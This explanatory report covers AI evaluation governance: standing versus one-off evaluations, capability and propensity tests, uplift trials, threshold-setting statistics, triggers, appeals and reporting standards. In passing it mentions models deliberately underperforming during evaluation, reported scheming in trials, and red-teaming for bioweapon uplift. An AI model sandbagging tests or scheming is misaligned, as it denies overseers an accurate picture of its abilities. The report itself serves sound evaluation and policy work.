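# Standing Evaluation Frameworks and One-Off Evaluations in AI Governance

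## What AI evaluations are and what makes a framework standing

An AI evaluation is a test or structured assessment of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers, government institutes, universities and private research groups run them, and the results now inform release decisions and law. Some evaluations belong to a standing framework, which fixes in advance when testing happens, who does it, what procedure they follow and what consequences the results have. Many others are one-off (or ad hoc) evaluations, which researchers run on their own initiative or for a single occasion, with no consequences fixed in advance.

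Policymakers must decide whether standing frameworks or a varied supply of one-off studies serve policy better, and how to get from a test result, often just a percentage, to a rule. The rule may be a threshold (the value of a measured quantity at which a requirement starts to apply), a reporting duty (a legal obligation to disclose results, risk assessments or incidents), or a condition on deployment (which a developer must meet before releasing a model or using it internally). Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, though laws define that group differently.

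### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do when asked or pushed, while its propensities are what it tends to do of its own accord. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours a certain gender or age group. The system can produce the best allocation, and does so when gender and age are absent, so a test of capability alone could easily miss the bias.

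Capability and propensity also require different mathematical models. In standard test theory, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability: P = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change around that difficulty, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A propensity, however, can cause errors by being too strong or too weak. One sample question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a reckless model errs by choosing the $500 gamble and an overcautious one by taking the $10. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where θ is now the propensity, and rescale the product so that success peaks between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. They then used instructions to push six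 families of models towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone.

Testers work differently depending on whether they are measuring capability or propensity. A capability test requires elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, because weak elicitation gives a falsely reassuring score. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do, so pushing it too hard distorts the result.

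Propensity testing is also the less developed of the two. The first version of the two-curve method covered only four traits, one of them a preference for red over blue, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has only recently extended the set. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model that writes code, assesses only one propensity, honesty, and describes this as an initial step. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already expects developers to examine propensities as well as capabilities.

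### From exam questions to controlled trials

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk on the work of the US think tank RAND, Kevin Wei (2025) orders capability tests from least to most realistic. More realistic tests, according to Wei, also require more time, human expertise and money.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are at the bottom. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, which testers can run on many models. Wei compares the multiple-choice kind to the questions in a school admissions exam. A computer can mark the answers. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that older language benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours. But broad collections of benchmarks soon become expensive, even at this level. One run of HELM, Stanford's broad collection, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for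 the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones.

At the next level up, the model gets no answer options and has to write its own reply. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between this format and multiple choice. A rule that set a passing score without specifying the format would leave developers considerable room to choose the one in which their model scores better.

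In long-task evaluations, the tester gives the model a complex goal and watches whether it can complete the steps needed to reach it with little or no help. The model acts as an agent that reads files, runs commands, and tries again when something fails, and every step costs money. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a common set of agent tests, the cheapest benchmark averaged $13 per run and the most expensive over $450. Its researchers skipped one pairing of model and benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs above $2,200 for a single pass of one software benchmark with the most expensive model.

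Some researchers have dropped the fixed task set. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had agents build a compiler that could handle the Linux kernel. A compiler is software that turns program text into something a machine can run. Projects like this are close to real work, but the samples are small, people often have to step in, the researchers judge the outcome by reading logs, and the projects are hard to repeat in the same form.

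The top rung is the human uplift study, usually a randomised controlled trial, which measures how much access to AI improves people's performance. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of the day. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it, so the trial found no significant difference on its main measure. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

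Those same models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks. Results also differed between studies that tested people using AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, also tested novices, but on written questions and computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The two results can both be right because the tasks and participants differed, but a minister who had read only one study would have had a very different idea of the risk from one who had read only the other.

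The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit evaluation group whose researcher helped run it. By the same account, creating one leading biology benchmark cost an estimated $0.4 million, but another cost $2.9 million, more than the trial. The big difference is that a benchmark can run again on next month's model, whereas trial researchers told Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, that a new model means recruiting new participants. METR replies that benchmarks lose much of their value within months, once models beat the experts, and that adding another model to a trial already under way is cheap.

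Timing may be the harder constraint. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each model in between. It makes an exception for releases that a developer cannot take back, since trial results that arrived after the release would be too late.

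### Four features of a standing framework

A proposal of that kind already has some parts of a standing framework. A complete framework has a set procedure, a trigger for testing, a responsible body and a prescribed consequence.

The procedure covers how testers choose the tests, how much effort they put into elicitation, and how they report what they find. The trigger is the event, date or result that creates a duty to test or to act. It can be a planned release, a date on a six-month schedule, a worrying score on a less intensive test, or the crossing of a compute threshold, which is based on the number of calculations used to train the model. The responsible body runs the tests or judges them, and two organisations can split that work. The consequence is what must happen after the result is known, from publishing it to holding back the model.

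Each of these can be fixed without fixing the others. A fixed procedure, for example, need not keep the same test questions, and for AI it probably should not, because models come to score so high on a test that it no longer distinguishes them, a problem called saturation. Weidinger and colleagues describe a precedent in car safety. Early efforts concentrated on driver error and later ones on the "crashworthiness" of the vehicle, an idea that in Europe grew to include pedestrians and cyclists. Testing continued while its focus changed. An AI framework could likewise require a comparison with human experts for every new model and replace the questions each year.

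NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, suggested a similar compromise in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024). Evaluators would share a parent standard and add modules for particular industries or types of model. The agency favoured replicable methods and standard reporting formats, but doubted that one test could suit both a self-driving car and a program that marks exams.

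A careful test may also have no consequence at all. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, observed that nobody was yet using such work for a "go/no-go" decision. It therefore recommended prioritizing detailed description of how people use AI over the statistical power needed for a yes-or-no answer. That is sensible for research, but a regulator who later wanted a yes or no could not simply attach a rule to a study of this design.

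An evaluation can also have consequences when there is no framework for testing and no statute required anyone to run it. NTIA pointed out that consumer protection law often already provides a remedy if an evaluation shows that a company's claim about its product is false.

Several governments set up bodies responsible for testing AI in 2023 and 2024. The UK and the US founded AI safety institutes in 2023, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have since followed the model. Developers gave the institutes access by voluntary agreement. In the EU, the AI Act's legal duties for developers of general-purpose models applied to new models from 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). California and New York then passed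 laws that require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations. In June 2026, a US presidential order set up a voluntary framework for the federal government to test frontier models.

### Four arrangements compared

Four familiar kinds of evaluation differ in how many of the features they fix.

| Evaluation | Procedure | Trigger | Responsible body | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic red-teaming paper | Chosen for the study | The researchers' own interest | None | None |
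| Benchmark series repeated on new models | Fixed | A new model, by custom | The group that maintains it | None |
| Company's own release test | Set by company policy | A planned release | The company | Set by the company |
| Test required by law | Duties fixed, test questions open | Set by law | The developer tests, a regulator supervises | Set by law |

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for ways to make a model cause harm or help someone else cause it. Wei mentions a RAND red-teaming study of whether access to AI models would help a malicious actor create a biological weapon. Academic researchers do similar studies of many other risks. They choose the question, the models and the method, and once they have published, nobody has to repeat the work or act on it. Paskov and colleagues write that red-teaming often lacks the controlled comparison needed to measure how much difference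 the AI made.

METR's measure of task length is the best-known repeated series. As Florian Brand explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, METR took a large number of coding problems, recorded how long each would take a person, from two minutes to two days, and then gave them to models. Because METR can apply the same method to each new model, the results form a trend that policymakers can follow. However, no law requires METR to test a given model, and nobody has to act if the trend rises steeply.

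Meta's report on its Code World Model describes a release test in which the company compared the model's scores on biology questions with those of human experts and other freely available models. Developers run tests like this under a company safety framework, which is their own published policy linking levels of capability to safeguards. In its framework, Meta says it will not release a model it rates as high risk and will stop developing one it rates as critical. On paper, the framework has all four features, but Meta wrote it, applies it to its own products and can amend it.

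The EU's AI Act sets the trigger in law rather than leaving it to the developer. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 calculations. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reports this threshold and notes doubts about whether it will keep identifying the right models. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice or by another route. Those that follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. According to CSET, they must repeat the process until every risk they have identified is acceptable. The European Commission can demand information, gain access to a model or order its recall. Neither the Act nor the Code names a benchmark or a passing score, so the developer first judges what a result means for the release, and the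 Commission can then challenge that judgement.

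## How a test result is turned into a rule

A score alone is not enough to act on. Wei advises evaluators to connect each result to a model of the real-world risk, a threshold, and an action that a policymaker has the power to take. A complete rule needs a few more links. Suppose a regulator wants to stop criminals from using an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom.

| Link in the chain | In the hospital example |
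|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Criminals shut down a hospital's computers and patients die |
| Model of how it would happen | Criminals who lack the skill to break in get an AI model to do it for them |
| Ability that makes it possible | Breaking into a well-defended network with little human help |
| Test that stands in for the ability | 40 practice break-ins on simulated networks |
| Threshold, with a safety margin | Solving 50% of the tasks, less an allowance for weak elicitation |
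| Decision rule | How sure the regulator must be that the model is over the threshold |
| Consequence | The developer may offer the model only to vetted users |
| Appeal and revision | The developer can contest the finding, and the regulator can change the tasks or the threshold |

The regulator can get any of these steps wrong, and care at a later step does not make up for a mistake at an earlier one. For example, even an excellent test would not protect the hospital if it measured the wrong ability.

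### From the harm to the test

Older safety-critical industries often start from a harm's severity and likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation, where a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

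Numbers like these work only if everyone knows which harms count. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that thresholds on ability suit risks to fundamental rights poorly, since a model's performance may not reveal them.

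The next link, the risk model, describes the route from the AI's ability to the harm. For the hospital, it might combine the number of criminal groups, the share that would use AI, the chance that each gets in, and the chance that a break-in leads to deaths. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a six-step way to build such models and tries it on AI-assisted cyberattacks. It argues for using numbers because events can prove them wrong, which is much harder with a prediction that risk will rise "significantly". The numbers can be very rough, though. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calls its own model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but maintains that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

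A risk model also fails if it leaves out a route to harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think evaluators who work with experts in the field might be able to cover the routes that human criminals would find. They are more doubtful about AI systems that act on their own, because these may find routes that no human has considered.

A low score is reassuring only if a model that can do the dangerous task must also be able to pass the test. If a model can get into a hospital's computer system by tricking a receptionist into giving up a password, failing at 40 technical break-ins doesn't show that it can't get in. Test questions can also differ from what people really ask. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another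 more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries were ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Developers who want a warning before a dangerous model exists can test for a precursor, an easier ability that they expect to appear earlier. Breaking into a small office network might be a precursor to breaking into a hospital's. The test gives enough warning only if the gap between the two abilities is large enough. According to Barnett and Thiergart, nobody can yet predict the size of that gap or be sure that it exists, and both abilities could appear in the same model.

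### Where to put the threshold

Koessler and colleagues compare two kinds of threshold for deciding whether a model may go ahead. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly, while a capability threshold marks the level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. They would use compute thresholds only as a first filter. They recommend that companies set the risk threshold first, use a risk model to find the level of ability that would exceed it, and then rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold. In the hospital example, the regulator would decide how many extra attacks a year society should accept. Experts would then estimate how well a model must do on the practice break-ins before it was likely to cause more than that, which would give the regulator a reason for the 50% figure.

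Fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for a company to decide after seeing the results that the risk is acceptable. It also lets a regulator treat different dangers alike, since deaths from a cyberattack and from a pathogen can be measured on the same scale. But there is little data from past incidents, so the estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement, and a company that knows the limit has an incentive to produce an estimate below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, having separate assessors each estimate a single step on the route to harm. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them.

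Other industries offer only limited guidance on the acceptable level of risk. In one survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries.

Companies have mostly set capability thresholds without this groundwork. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm but mostly left out how likely that was. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still found that capability thresholds often neglect likelihood and outside factors, such as who the attackers are. Some thresholds are also barely specified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework in which the company promises to measure accuracy on public biology benchmarks but doesn't say what level of accuracy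 would be worrying, so no rule follows from the result.

The threshold also needs a safety margin, because evaluators may not bring out everything a model can do. Suppose experience suggests that determined criminals with better tools would solve ten percentage points more of the hospital tasks than the evaluators did. The regulator should then lower the threshold from 50% to 40%, which a model that solves 17 of the 40 tasks (42.5%) would exceed.

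The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, requires developers who sign the Code to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. Developers must then apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that company frameworks often have no such margin.

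It is hard to say how large the margin should be. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators could justify their elicitation by having better access than the public, for example to a version of the model without safety training. For a model that might cause harm by acting on its own, evaluators would have to get close to the true limit of its ability, and the model might deliberately underperform. A very wide margin can also cause problems, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

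Many companies avoid an absolute limit and look only at how much risk a new model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Suppose a rule lets each new model score up to five points more than the last one on the hospital tasks. Ten releases that each add four points would all pass, even though together they raise the score by 40. Wei compares this to boiling a frog, as do Ziosi and colleagues. A fixed baseline avoids the problem.

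Comparing models also takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that if an old model produces harmful output 1% of the time and a new one 0.5% of the time, a benchmark of 520 prompts has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Setting a separate threshold for each danger leaves another gap, because a model could be just below every threshold while its combined risk is too high. Koessler and colleagues report that the US aerospace industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. According to Ziosi and colleagues, company frameworks for AI often have no rule for adding up risks.

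### Seventeen tasks out of forty

Return to the model that solved 17 of 40 tasks, and set the safety margin aside so that the threshold is 50%. The measured score of 42.5% is below it. But 40 tasks are only a sample of all the networks a criminal might attack, and a different 40 would have given a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. With p for the measured share, n for the number of tasks and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

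(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For p = 0.425 and n = 40, the interval runs from 28.5% to 57.8%. The 50% threshold lies inside it, so the same result can lead to different decisions depending on how the rule treats uncertainty. Under a precautionary rule, the regulator acts if the true score may exceed the threshold. It therefore restricts the model, because the top of the interval is above 50%. Under a proof-first rule, the regulator acts only if the true score almost certainly exceeds the threshold. Since the bottom of the interval is far below 50%, it does not restrict the model.

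On a 40-task test, the precautionary rule restricts any model that solves at least 14 tasks, while the proof-first rule restricts only models that solve at least 27. A longer test would narrow the range of scores over which the two rules differ. A model that solved 170 of 400 tasks would also score 42.5%, but its interval would run only from about 38% to 47%, and neither rule would restrict it.

### What a mistake costs

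A regulator can choose between these rules by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false alarm restricts a safe model, at a cost of C_false, and a miss leaves a dangerous one unrestricted, at a cost of C_miss. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous. Leaving the model alone then has an expected cost of P × C_miss, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_false. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

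P × C_miss > (1 − P) × C_false, which rearranges to P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the regulator should restrict any model with more than a 1 in 21 (about 4.8%) chance of being dangerous, even if it is probably safe.

For the hospital test, suppose that a model is dangerous if its true score is above 50%, and that the regulator thought every score equally likely before the test. A result of 17 out of 40 then leaves about a 17% chance that the true score is above 50%. That is well over the 4.8% threshold, so the regulator should act. At 17%, acting makes sense whenever a miss does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

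The rules based on intervals also imply how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody states it. On the same assumptions, the precautionary rule leads to action at roughly a 2.5% chance of danger, which makes sense if a miss is about 39 times as bad as a false alarm. The proof-first rule waits for roughly 97.5%, which implies the reverse ratio. Whoever chooses the confidence level is therefore judging how bad each mistake is, perhaps without noticing. Koessler and colleagues treat the balance between the two mistakes as a value judgement that regulators or companies must make when they set a threshold.

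The simple formula assumes that acting removes the danger completely. If vetting users would prevent only half the damage, the benefit of acting halves and the cut-off rises from 4.8% to about 9%. The regulator also needs an estimate of P, which a score provides only if the earlier links hold.

Kaur uses the same cost rule to calculate how many answers a model must give in testing, with none harmful, to justify its release. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have an elevated rate of harmful output or half that rate. If the elevated rate is one in 100, the model must give 915 harmless answers. If it is one in 10,000, the model must give 92,097. If a miss is 20 times as bad instead, both numbers fall by only about a third.

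Kaur calculates that if a test finds no harm in 520 prompts, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about one in 174. That limit is useful for common harms but close to useless for a rare catastrophe, where even the largest practical test may have too few prompts.

A more discriminating test can provide evidence that a longer one cannot. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, its failure lowers the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds, its failure doesn't change the odds. To tell these campaigns apart, evaluators have to try them on a reference model known to be dangerous and estimate their success rate against safe models. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate against them.

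### Several tests at once

Regulators seldom have just one test. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a safe model, the chance that none does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a safe model has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. But if ten varied and independent tests each have only a 20% chance of finding a real hazard, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so together they find it 89% of the time.

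More tests therefore find more hazards and raise more false alarms. If each of the ten tests also has a 5% false-alarm rate, and the regulator acts on a single alarm, it will restrict 40% of safe models. Requiring two alarms reduces that to about 9%, but the chance of catching a real hazard falls from 89% to 62%. The better rule again depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with restricting a safe model.

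These figures all assume that the tests are independent. Tests that use similar tasks and the same elicitation method will tend to miss the same things. If ten tests always give the same result, their joint chance of finding the hazard is 20%, the same as for a single test. If they amount to two independent tests, it is 36%. Overlap also reduces false alarms. Twenty tests that amount to four independent ones would raise a false alarm on a safe model about 19% of the time, not 64%. False reassurance is probably the greater danger, because a regulator that sees ten passes may believe the tests had an 89% chance of catching the problem.

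The same thing happens inside a single benchmark when its writers produce many prompts from a few templates. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. Kaur finds that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number of prompts is 29% of the actual number.

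### Consequences and triggers

Crossing a threshold can have drastic or mild consequences. Ziosi and colleagues contrast tripwires such as Meta's with thresholds that trigger progressively stronger safeguards. While a risk remains unacceptable, the EU Code requires the developer to add safeguards and, where necessary, to restrict, withhold or recall the model. Koessler and colleagues mention milder options, such as informing the board or the regulator, or requiring further in-depth tests.

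If a false alarm leads only to more testing, it may do only 1/200 as much harm as a miss, and the cut-off falls to about 0.5%. A regulator can then use a sensitive first test, because a more careful second test will clear most of the wrongly flagged models before anyone restricts them. The Code allows a similar approach, in which developers run lighter tests at points they choose during a model's life and carry out a broader or deeper assessment if the results warrant it.

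Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification from ETSI, a European standards body. Under the specification, some assessment cycles begin on a schedule, and others begin when a developer updates the model, the data shift, or performance becomes abnormal. Every cycle follows the same steps and compares automated measurements with thresholds that the organisation derived beforehand from its legal and other duties.

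The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code also has both calendar and event triggers. A developer must review its safety framework at least every 12 months and send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. The event triggers include placing a model on the market, a serious incident, and a material change such as further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed version goes on sale.

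Each kind of trigger misses changes that the other would catch. If a model passes its annual test in January and gains access to hacking tools in February, annual testing alone would leave it untested for 11 months. An event trigger works only if someone notices the event and agrees that it counts. A developer could release ten small updates, none of them "material", that together make a very different model, and only a scheduled test would be certain to detect the change. The Code's 12-month review happens sooner if the developer has grounds to think that its framework no longer works, which seems a sensible way to combine the two triggers.

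### Appeal and revision

A rule with a cut-off of 4.8% will restrict many safe models, so developers need a way to contest a finding. The European Commission's *Article 52* page explains how the EU's AI Act handles disputes over whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model meets the Act's criterion must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue at the same time that the model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The developer may then ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

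A developer must wait six months before asking for another look at a wrongly designated model, and by then the model may be out of date. To address the opposite mistake, the Act lets a scientific panel alert the Commission to a model that may have escaped designation.

Sometimes the threshold is wrong or the test is out of date. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to base thresholds on the outcome they want and to provide a way to change them later. That includes changing the quantity measured as well as the number. In the hospital example, raising the threshold from 50% to 60% would not help if the tasks no longer resembled real networks.

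### What a report must contain

Outsiders can apply or contest a rule only if they know how the evaluators got the test result behind it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard covers only how a test is reported, so a poor test could still meet it in full.

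Several of its items correspond to links in the chain. A report should explain which threat the test relates to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. It should identify the exact version of the model, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods, because a model tested with safeguards on can look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. It should give the uncertainty and the number of runs, and either compare the score with human performance or explain why it does not. McCaslin and colleagues also want to know how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed, and what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong.

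Small omissions from a report can make a result hard to use. For its report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a published biology benchmark but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended to make them harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues see value in such changes, but readers can understand them only if the report documents them well.

In another example, from Kaur, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what matters to users. Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator in nine public documents from frontier developers.

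Under Kaur's template, the developer reports those two numbers, the correlation between trials, the procedure's success rates against dangerous and acceptable models, and the cost ratio behind the decision. If a harm is probably too rare for the test to detect, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it is relying on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds commitments made before the evaluation and any criteria for repeating it. *EvalCards* (2025) reviews the literature on faults in reporting and how they affect people who rely on the reports.

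Under the EU Code, a developer must explain in its report why it considers the risks acceptable, describe its safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, it must update the report. It must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves.

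Full publication could help the criminals the test is about. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from that body in the public report.

Barnett and Thiergart would go well beyond disclosure by requiring developers to list every assumption behind their evaluations and justify it to outside experts, and by letting regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and exposes weak assumptions. But they believe that nobody can currently justify several of these assumptions for AI systems that act on their own. A regulator that adopted their proposal in full might therefore have to stop the development of high-risk models regardless of their test scores.

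## The case for standing frameworks tied to triggers

In the hospital example, the regulator knew what a bad result would lead to. Most evaluations have no such plan, and supporters of standing frameworks think this not only wastes information but also leads people to ignore the tests over time. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes this argument in detail in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. He focuses on the tests' political future and takes no position on their scientific quality.

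Leicht's post is undated, but he wrote it when OpenAI's o1 model was new. His website lists an earlier copy, *Problems in the AI Eval Political Economy*, directly above his reaction to the September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The post therefore dates from late 2024, before most of today's AI laws applied.

### Four worries about tests without a policy structure

Leicht begins with conflicts of interest. Many prominent evaluation organisations get their money from the same funders as the policy groups that lobby for evaluations, so those groups are in effect lobbying for their sister organisations' budgets. Leicht also sees problems with for-profit testing, citing Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047 while involved in Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. That overlap ended, but Leicht thinks it had arguably lost the bill a lot of support by then.

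He also thinks that evaluators have an incentive to produce frightening results about capability. A headline about a scheming model attracts almost as much attention if the model schemed in 1% of trials as in 50%. Developers may welcome the headline too, since a model clever enough to scheme sounds like a powerful product. Careful work on how often models misbehave of their own accord gets less attention, and people start to suspect that evaluators are part of the industry's marketing.

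The two sides of the debate read the same finding in opposite ways. A typical finding is that a model did something alarming under certain conditions. Worried readers focus on what the model did, while sceptics focus on the conditions and reply that someone told it to misbehave. Leicht compares this to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. If a law barred scheming models from the internet, the two camps would disagree about whether any given test had shown scheming. Abdu and Jacobs, in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, attribute part of the problem to evaluation metrics, which they say sound objective but are ill-defined and rest on different political foundations.

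Leicht's last worry is that everyone is getting used to inaction. Developers publish alarming results and release the model anyway, and evaluators rarely say whether the developers should have. If the results show serious danger now, he argues, evaluators should be calling publicly for a halt. But Leicht believes they show only where the technology is heading, which makes the alarm premature and will lead people to discount the next warning. Sceptics will be able to say that evaluators also worried about o1 and nothing terrible happened after its release.

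In the same passage, Leicht writes that no jurisdiction required new models to "clear specific eval results before release". That was too broad even in 2024, because China already required a security assessment before many public chatbots could launch, though its tests mostly concerned forbidden content. The statement was fair for the dangerous capabilities Leicht had in mind. The EU had passed its AI Act, but the duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

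Leicht proposes that evaluators end with a recommendation, somewhere between "don't release this at all" and "release this with no limitations", and make clear whether a finding concerns the model at hand or the direction of the technology. Evaluators may be reluctant to make judgements that go beyond measurement, so he suggests that a neutral body could combine their results and make the recommendation instead. Outsiders could then check who had raised a false alarm about a given model.

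A recommendation is still only advice, but a developer that ignored "don't release this at all" would have to do so in public. The remedy does less to address conflicts of interest, and a law that required testing could make them worse by guaranteeing evaluators a market. Leicht would therefore separate the companies that run tests from the people who decide when to require testing. To reduce conflicting interpretations, he wants more tests of propensity and, for misuse, better estimates of how much harm a model's help would add.

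*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* starts from similar premises but reaches a much harsher conclusion. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had published the assumptions behind its work, including that regulations require independent audits and action after a worrying result. The essay replies that no such regulations exist. It argues that testing without them is worth little and may do harm, because it leaves the public to prove a model is dangerous when the developer should have to prove it is safe.

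Commenters on the essay objected that the EU, California, New York and others have passed AI laws, and that legislators can require testing more easily if competent testers already exist. One pointed to US drug regulation, which had decades of weaker rules before companies were required, from 1962, to prove that their drugs worked.

### Four arguments for deciding in advance

The argument for committing in advance is that people judge a danger more honestly before they know what they would lose by acting on it. Once a model has failed a test, its developer has already paid for the training and may be watching a competitor prepare a release. Holden Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", which settle the response beforehand. For instance, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers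 cannot easily get that help from it, and must delay release or development if necessary. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that safety evaluations exist to create Schelling points for action. A Schelling point is a choice people converge on without negotiating, because each expects the others to pick it too. A company that pauses alone may lose customers, but that risk is smaller if everyone recognises the same result as the signal to pause. Ngo adds that people who do not know what action their test should lead to would often do better to work that out first.

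However, he is wary of tests built around a single threshold, because they are useful only while models are close to it. He prefers measures that can track improvement over several orders of magnitude. He also expects product releases, demonstrations and narrowly avoided disasters to prompt more action than evaluations do, unless an evaluation's designers can explain why theirs would be different.

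A threshold set in advance also protects against small increases that add up unnoticed, which Wei compares to a boiling frog. For the response to a crossed threshold, Wei suggests pointing officials to tools they already have, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention.

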